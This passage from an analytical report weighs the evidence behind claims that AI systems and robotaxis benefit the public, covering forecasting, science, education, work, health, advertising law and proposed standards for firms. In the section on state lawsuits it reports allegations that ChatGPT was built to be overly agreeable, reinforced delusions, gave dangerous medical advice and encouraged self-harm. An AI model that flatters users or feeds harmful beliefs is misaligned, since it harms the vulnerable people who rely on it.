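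The NHC's forecasters began using AI models during the 2025 season, so even this comparison isn't between forecasting with AI and forecasting without it. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the center first verified and tested the models with its partners. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reported that in 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the blends forecasters rely on. If DeepMind's model improves the official forecast, the gap between the two shrinks, and the comparison understates what the model contributes.

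#### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead over the official path forecasts still grew in 2026. Through September 6, its forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026). On wind speed, the model was about level with the official forecast, and one of the NHC's own blends of models, which corrects each model for its past errors, did best.

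These figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. They probably depend mostly on Pacific storms, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms all year (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), and its only hurricane, Isaias, became one in October. The NHC published its full scores for 2025 in March 2026, so the official result for 2026 is still some months away.

Forecasts for Isaias followed the same pattern as the season's. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that conventional models at first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. The NHC's blended forecast was more accurate on the storm's strength. One storm is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with those for many others.

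The people who scored the forecasts are not entirely independent of DeepMind. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who supplied the 2026 scores, is a co-author of DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, as are Cangialosi and Martinez. This matters less than it would in most fields, because the NHC has every forecast on file before the storm arrives, the main measure is a distance, and the official report shows plainly where DeepMind did worse.

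#### From accuracy to warning

The NHC issues hurricane warnings about 36 hours before it expects dangerous winds. DeepMind's model doesn't change that schedule, so a more accurate forecast doesn't automatically give people an extra day of warning. Better forecasts could let officials order evacuations earlier or warn fewer people needlessly. For 2026, the NHC shrank most of the circles that make up its forecast cone by up to 8%, but it bases their size on five years of forecast errors, and only one of those years included AI models.

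People also need forecasts that stay consistent from one update to the next. Lowry explains that the NHC gives up some accuracy for consistency, because a town can't order an evacuation and cancel it six hours later. DeepMind's model had the smallest errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its early forecasts shifted erratically, a problem that average error doesn't measure.

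Google DeepMind describes one outcome. It says the model helped the NHC predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and make landfall in Jamaica in October 2025, giving emergency teams time to prepare. That is plausible, but the lab gives no estimate of the lives or property saved. Such an estimate would require working out what warning the NHC would have issued without the model. The lab has also released the model for anyone to use, so agencies that could not have built their own may benefit too.

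### Science: hours saved and ideas untested

In November 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that society would soon feel the benefits of AI in science more directly. One of its examples was a demonstration of speed on one task, in which its Gemini model extracted data from the relevant papers in a collection of 200,000 within a day.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) draws on 15 million Gemini interactions, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Most of its authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, and the others include researchers at MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists surveyed said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

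The seven hours are users' own estimate, with no control group. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Nearly half of the respondents said they used AI every day. Among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it keeps a little over five.

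About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. In a hypothetical project with four weeks of reading, coding and writing and six weeks of laboratory work, halving the desk work with AI would cut the total time by 20%, from ten weeks to eight. Even if AI eliminated the desk work, the project would still take six weeks.

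A backlog can grow even when science hasn't slowed down, though. A team that used to have 10 ideas a month and test 8 might now have 15 and test 9, so its backlog would grow by 6 a month instead of 2. To find out whether AI has sped up discovery, researchers would have to count tested results, which the survey question doesn't measure. Some of the untested ideas may also be bad ones that nobody would have written down before.

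Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines*, published in July 2026, names how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question facing science funders. The difficulty varies by field. Hall explains that researchers can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but they have to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm what an AI model predicts about it. The clearest results are therefore in mathematics, where AI systems have solved long-open problems.

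Benefits to individual scientists may also differ from benefits to science. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus*, found that researchers who use AI gain more influence, while research as a whole concentrates on fewer topics. Scientists in the Google survey also reported a shift toward safer questions. The public loses from this shift because it benefits from unexpected discoveries, and figures for hours saved would not include that loss.

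#### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

Two other labs published studies of scientists in November 2026, and both mainly measure usage. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), whose three authors all work for or with OpenAI, analyzes more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and scientists followed up on about a third of the answers, for example to ask for a check or a revision.

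Scientists' follow-ups show that they don't simply accept what ChatGPT gives them, but not whether the final paper was better. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) makes a similar point about usage data from OpenAI and Google, which describe how scientists use AI but not whether it changes how they divide up the work.

Liao and colleagues also report that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The sample was 250 people, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), and the question asked them to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are forecasts by people who already use the product, and would be more useful if OpenAI asked the same scientists in a few years what had happened.

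### Learning: better homework, and sometimes worse exams

When OpenAI introduced a study mode in July 2025, it said ChatGPT was becoming one of the world's most widely used learning tools. Research on whether students learn more has lagged far behind that usage. Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52, about 3%, that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped in every study.

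An experiment in Turkey shows why the type of use matters. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics classes. During practice sessions, some classes had an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some had only their books. The students then took an exam without AI.

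| Group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better than books only | 17% worse than books only |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% better than books only | About the same as books only |

Judged by the practice problems alone, both chatbots would have looked very successful. Students with the ordinary chatbot mostly used it to get answers. They didn't realize they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would also have missed the harm.

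Other trials have found gains in learning. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, evaluated a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which students used a GPT-4 chatbot with a teacher's guidance. Their test scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations compared with those of students randomly left out, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But the students left out got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from more hours of supervised study, which a program without AI could also provide.

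### Work: faster tasks, little change in pay

OpenAI claimed in February 2026 that its Codex software gives anyone "the power of a top engineer". Workers' own estimates of what AI does for them are more modest and vary widely. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults, conducted for Northeastern University in the summer of 2026. It found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly, and 33% use it at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% who say it saves them eight hours or more a week account for over half of all the hours saved.

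The main problem with such estimates is that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit evaluator METR, gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and allowed AI tools on a random half of them. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025 and today's are far more capable, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current products. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason for caution about any survey of hours saved, including Google's.

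In a controlled experiment, Noy and Zhang (2023), *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks such as press releases. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work 18% higher. But the tasks were self-contained, and in an actual job the writer might also have to research facts, wait for approval or persuade a client.

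Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant based on OpenAI's models, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most. The best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

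Faster work with AI doesn't necessarily raise workers' pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and hours had not changed, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so the study doesn't cover the effects of more capable AI agents since then.

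#### Young workers' jobs

Three studies published in 2026 looked at the people who might lose from AI, those trying to start a career. They reached different conclusions.

| Country | Study | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *No Widespread Displacement* | In the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds is 19% below that of their peers |
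| France | Banque de France, *Generative AI* | Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has dropped more in exposed occupations, but total headcount has not visibly fallen |
| Canada | Statistics Canada, as reported by Head Topics | No broad evidence that AI has cut hiring much, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Hiring can fall while headcount stays level for a time, since a firm that stops recruiting still has its current staff. The American figure is a relative gap, not a count of lost jobs. If young people's employment fell from 100 to 90 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 111 in others, the gap would be 19%, though only ten jobs had disappeared.

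The Canadian result is the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the drop in youth hiring. If hiring also fell in work where AI is of little use, a weak economy may explain much of the drop. AI could still have had an added effect in exposed jobs, as the French data suggest. It could also raise productivity while reducing openings for beginners. An assistant that helps novices perform better, like the one in the customer support study, may let a company manage with fewer of them.

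### Health and wellbeing: fewer errors, uncertain recovery

In May 2025, OpenAI introduced HealthBench, a test that scores models on 5,000 simulated medical conversations, and wrote that improving human health would be one of the defining impacts of AGI. Doctors wrote the scoring rules, which makes the test more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. HealthBench measures the quality of a model's replies but not their effect on patients' health.

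OpenAI also took part in a much closer test of the claim, a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by the Kenyan company Penda Health (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Some clinicians had an assistant based on an OpenAI model that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. Penda and OpenAI both had an interest in the result, and their staff were among the researchers.

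The patients' own reports showed no clear difference. In the group whose clinicians had the assistant, 3.8% later said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a study has to be very large to detect a reduction in bad outcomes. The evidence supports a claim that the assistant reduces errors, but not yet that it makes patients healthier.

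Mental health trials have found larger effects, but for a product that no AI lab sells. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for therapy. Among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, those who used it for four weeks improved more than those on a waiting list. Users with depression reported an average 51% drop in symptoms. Comparison with a waiting list tends to make any treatment look better, because people on the list know they are getting none. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages for safety. People who confide in a general-purpose chatbot have neither this supervision nor a chatbot designed for therapy.

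In a four-week study by MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT daily (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak and to have a particular kind of conversation. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people.

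Participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot, so lonely people may have talked to it more. A trial that randomly limited some people's use could test whether heavy use also makes people lonelier. Either way, treating usage as a measure of benefit is risky, because the heaviest users, who add most to a lab's message count, were also doing worst.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own classification of conversations, which outsiders can't repeat, and it doesn't show how those people would have felt without ChatGPT.

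## What evidence should a firm have to show, and who can require it?

American firms need evidence before they advertise a factual claim about a product. But they don't have to publish it, and a claim as vague as OpenAI's mission needs none. A better standard would make firms say in advance what they will measure and let outsiders check the result. Regulators can demand parts of this from robotaxi operators, but much less from AI labs.

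### Advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive marketing, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it. In a policy statement, FTC (1984) applies this rule to objective claims about a product, including implied ones. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have those tests. If an ad doesn't indicate how much evidence the firm has, the commission decides how much is reasonable by weighing factors such as the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence and the views of experts.

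A firm must have evidence for a claim before advertising it. If it doesn't, it breaks the law even if a later study proves the claim true, although the commission may then decide not to prosecute.

An accuracy figure applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. In April 2025, the FTC accused the software firm Workado of falsely advertising its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. Independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, little better than chance. The agency alleged that Workado's model was effective only at classifying academic writing.

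The FTC approved the final order that August. Under the order, Workado may not claim that its detector works unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. Each violation of such an order can cost up to $53,088.

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen cases that the FTC filed over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned marketing to other businesses. In the newest case, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 to settle charges that they had deceived customers about an AI marketing service, the FTC (2026) announced in August. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wants it to apply existing law to AI "no differently" than to anything else, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence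 Claims*.

The advertising industry also reviews claims itself, through its National Advertising Division. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) explains that the division has criticized AI firms for basing productivity claims on users' impressions rather than measurements. By that standard, an ad could not rely on a survey in which users estimate the hours they saved. The division's decisions are not legally binding, but regulators and lawyers cite them.

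The main weakness of the FTC's rule is secrecy. The agency asks firms for their evidence privately and rarely discloses an investigation before finishing it, so a firm can comply without the public seeing its data. Waymo publishes far more than the rule requires.

### Investors and the states

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what firms tell investors. In January 2025, it announced settled charges against Presto Automation, whose software takes orders at drive-through restaurants (SEC, 2025). Presto had reported that the software completed an exceptionally high share of orders without human intervention. The SEC found that this figure meant only that the restaurant's own staff had not stepped in, and that workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, had processed the vast majority of the orders.

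A similar case may be the first to reach trial, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app Nate, raised more than $40 million after saying that AI completed the app's purchases with a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors placed the orders by hand. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. Most earlier cases settled, so courts have rarely ruled on how far the law reaches.

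States can sue under their own consumer protection laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one set of allegations rather than eight independent findings. *Texas Lawsuit Against OpenAI Could Serve as Template for AI Litigation* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a newsletter's report that Texas has also sued, but gives no details.

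The eight states allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks. They say that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and simulate compassion, and that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

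According to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders, and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

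That average doesn't answer the allegation, because the states are worried about heavy users. If 95 of every 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for 5 minutes a day and the other five used it for three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless their makers can show that the models are aligned with human values. Restricting development goes well beyond what consumer law usually covers, which is what a firm sells and what it tells customers.

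### Why a vague mission escapes

These rules largely don't apply to OpenAI's mission because they cover only statements that can be false or misleading. The FTC's rule covers objective claims, and the SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned specific claims about what a product does. Under state law, the test is whether a statement would mislead a reasonable consumer. OpenAI's mission describes an aim, and proof that ChatGPT harmed someone would not show that the company lacks that aim. Harmed members of the public also can't sue to enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors.

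Fleischaker advises firms to separate aspirations from current abilities, because a claim in the present tense needs evidence that exists now. This is sensible legal advice, but it means the law gives firms a reason to be vague. For example, Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes exposes it to more legal risk than a promise to benefit everybody would.

Florida's case may test whether a company's statement of its mission can be deceptive. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and alleges that such statements falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe. A parent might well take the statement as that assurance, though OpenAI could answer that describing a priority does not guarantee a result. But the complaint also relies on more concrete statements, including messages to parents about teenagers' safety, so Florida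 could win without the court deciding that question.

### What researchers ask for

Researchers have developed stricter standards of evidence for automated cars than the law requires. One is the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which a group from universities, insurers and industry wrote for studies that compare automated cars with human drivers. Its fifteen recommendations cover the validity of the comparison, openness about data and methods, and the interpretation of results. For example, a study should count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road for both automated cars and human drivers.

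Waymo designed its method to comply with the checklist, and its researchers published an assessment of their own 2025 paper against it. Work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard. The checklist helps readers judge a study, but it can't make a firm release data, and it applies only after cars have driven many miles.

Before deployment, a firm can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Waymo uses one to decide whether its cars are ready and treats its crash record as a later check.

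A firm's safety case and its results after deployment can each expose mistakes in the other. A safety case rests on assumptions about how the cars will behave, and only service on real streets can show whether those assumptions hold. Waymo's recalls over school buses and flooded roads addressed faults that its work before release had missed. Regulators could ask a firm to include a predicted injury rate in its safety case, then compare it with the actual rate.

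Firms write their own safety cases, which is one reason to want tests by outsiders. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, describe a two-part test developed at the University of Michigan. They argue that existing safety standards focus on a vehicle's features and malfunctions rather than on how it behaves in traffic.

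The first part resembles a driving test. The car faces 14 situations, such as an unprotected left turn or a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, at several levels of difficulty. It faces each version three times and fails the situation if it collides in any run.

The second part estimates a crash rate from simulated traffic. Crashes are so rare in ordinary driving that a realistic simulation would have to run for a very long time, so the researchers make dangerous moments more common and then correct for it. If the simulation makes sudden lane changes 1,000 times as frequent as on real roads, each crash they cause counts as a thousandth of a crash. Before this adjustment, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records.

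The researchers tried the test on Autoware, a free, open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 situations and hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases without a crosswalk. Its estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that Autoware stopped unexpectedly in some roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem.

Autoware is much less capable than Waymo's system, so these results don't show how well the test would distinguish a good commercial car from a slightly better one. The simulated traffic also covers only daytime driving in good weather at up to 30 miles per hour. Still, a test like this could reveal a dangerous car before it carries passengers, which a crash record can't do.

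### Five requirements

Together, these standards suggest what a firm should have to show before it claims a public benefit:

1. It names the outcome and the comparison before it collects the results.
2. It publishes exposure data, meaning how much people used the product, where and when.
3. It opens the raw data to outside researchers, with protection for users' privacy.
4. It counts the effects on people who don't use the product.
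5. It says what result would make it withdraw the claim.

The second requirement is the hardest for AI labs to meet. Without exposure data, a count of crashes can't be turned into a rate, as with Tesla's robotaxis, and neither can a count of harms from chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues propose a fixed form for questions about such rates, which names who is at risk, what exposes them, the event to count and the period. In a case study, they asked how many conversations a year about suicide or self-harm in the United States involve a chatbot that encourages it or fails to discourage it.

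A public database of AI incidents had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From the 2025 entries, the researchers estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of those entries describe individual people, so most of the estimated cases must come from entries that each cover many conversations. One of these draws on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase from 2024 therefore reflects what companies and others reported at least as much as what chatbots did. A reliable estimate would require the labs' own records.

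The table applies the five requirements to Waymo's claim that its cars are "already making roads safer" and to OpenAI's claim that anyone using its Codex software can have "the power of a top engineer".

| Requirement | Waymo | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and comparison | Injury crashes per mile, against human drivers in the same areas | Neither the work nor the engineers specified |
| Exposure data | Miles by area, which outsiders have to take on trust | Weekly users only |
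| Raw data | Files of crashes, mileage and benchmarks | None |
| Non-users | Injuries to anyone in the crash, but not the effects of added driving | Not counted |
| Grounds for withdrawal | None stated | None stated |

Waymo does well on the first requirement. It published the injury comparison after its cars had driven 7.1 million miles, so it had named that outcome before almost all of the 271.3 million miles it now reports. Its data show that its cars crash less per mile, but its claim of "making roads safer" also depends on how much driving the cars add. Waymo could help settle this by publishing data on whether and how its passengers would have traveled without it.

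Waymo could also easily set a point at which it would withdraw the claim. In their most recent 50 million miles, roughly, its cars had about 28 injury crashes, compared with about 160 expected under the benchmark. The company could promise to stop making the claim if its cars had more than 80 injury crashes over a similar distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would almost certainly exceed that limit, and one that performed like today's would almost certainly stay below it.

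OpenAI's claim meets none of the five, although it may be true for many tasks. To test it, the company could give people who can't program a set of real software jobs to do with Codex, and give the same jobs to experienced engineers. Independent graders would score the results without knowing who produced them. OpenAI could commit to dropping the claim if fewer than half of the beginners matched the typical engineer. It would also have to count harm to people who rely on the finished software, such as harm from security flaws that a beginner wouldn't notice.

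### Who could impose them

The rules for robotaxis would be the easiest for federal regulators to extend. Regulators could require firms to report mileage under the Standing General Order, as IIHS has asked. California's quarterly reports from robotaxi operators show that this is practical.

The reporting rules for AI labs are much weaker. Mengesha and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but nobody has to combine or publish them, and the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms. California's law on frontier AI, and a New York law that applies from 2027, cover only a handful of developers and mostly catastrophic events, and impose no duty to inform the public. None of these laws requires a lab to show that its products did any good.

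California's attorney general may have the most direct power over a lab's claim of public benefit, and could ask OpenAI to name an outcome and a comparison in each progress report that its restructuring agreement requires.

### The cost of waiting

The strongest objection to strict standards is that delay causes avoidable deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It modeled hundreds of scenarios for how quickly the cars would improve and spread. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

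Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year and automated cars would replace a tenth of its driving. If the cars were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent 400 deaths a year, so a ten-year delay would lead to 4,000 more deaths. If they were 80% safer, the delay would lead to 32,000 more. Waiting for better cars saves lives only if the early ones are more dangerous than human drivers, or if releasing them early slows later progress, for instance because a bad crash turns the public against them.

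The argument assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer. Demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths by the test in RAND's 2016 report would take about 22 billion miles, more than a century of driving at Waymo's 2026 pace. A regulator that required this proof before allowing the cars would in effect ban them.

In 2025, Jonathan Slotkin made a similar argument from public health, comparing Waymo's record with a medical trial stopped early. The argument is strong because human drivers injure people at a known and much higher rate while everyone waits for certainty.

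But before a trial starts, researchers usually decide what they will measure and how good a result would justify stopping, and an independent committee often examines the data. So the analogy supports the first, third and fifth requirements. It is also weaker for deaths, which Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to measure well.

Strict rules on claims can also do harm. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* cites cereal ads with health information, which set off competition that taught the public more about food. The claims would have done little harm if false, and because they seem to have been true, they did a great deal of good. Similarly, if a rule kept Waymo from publishing its results, some people might keep driving themselves when a safer ride was available.

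Most of these drawbacks disappear if regulators decide separately whether a firm may deploy a product and whether it may claim a benefit. A regulator can let a small fleet operate on the strength of a safety case and outside tests, allow more cars as injury data accumulate, and stop the service if something goes wrong, all without proof that the service saves lives. The firm does need that proof before it claims to save lives, but withholding the claim takes no cars off the road.

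Requiring evidence could still keep some true information from the public, but narrower claims mostly avoid this problem. Waymo can already say that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than its estimate for human drivers in five areas. Similarly, OpenAI can sell a useful chatbot without proving that it benefits humanity, although the company still has to answer for the harm the chatbot does.

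The two decisions overlap when a firm uses a benefit claim to argue against restrictions, as Uber did with its million-car goal in New York. The city should then give the claim no weight until the firm names the outcome it expects and agrees to hand over the trip records needed to check it.
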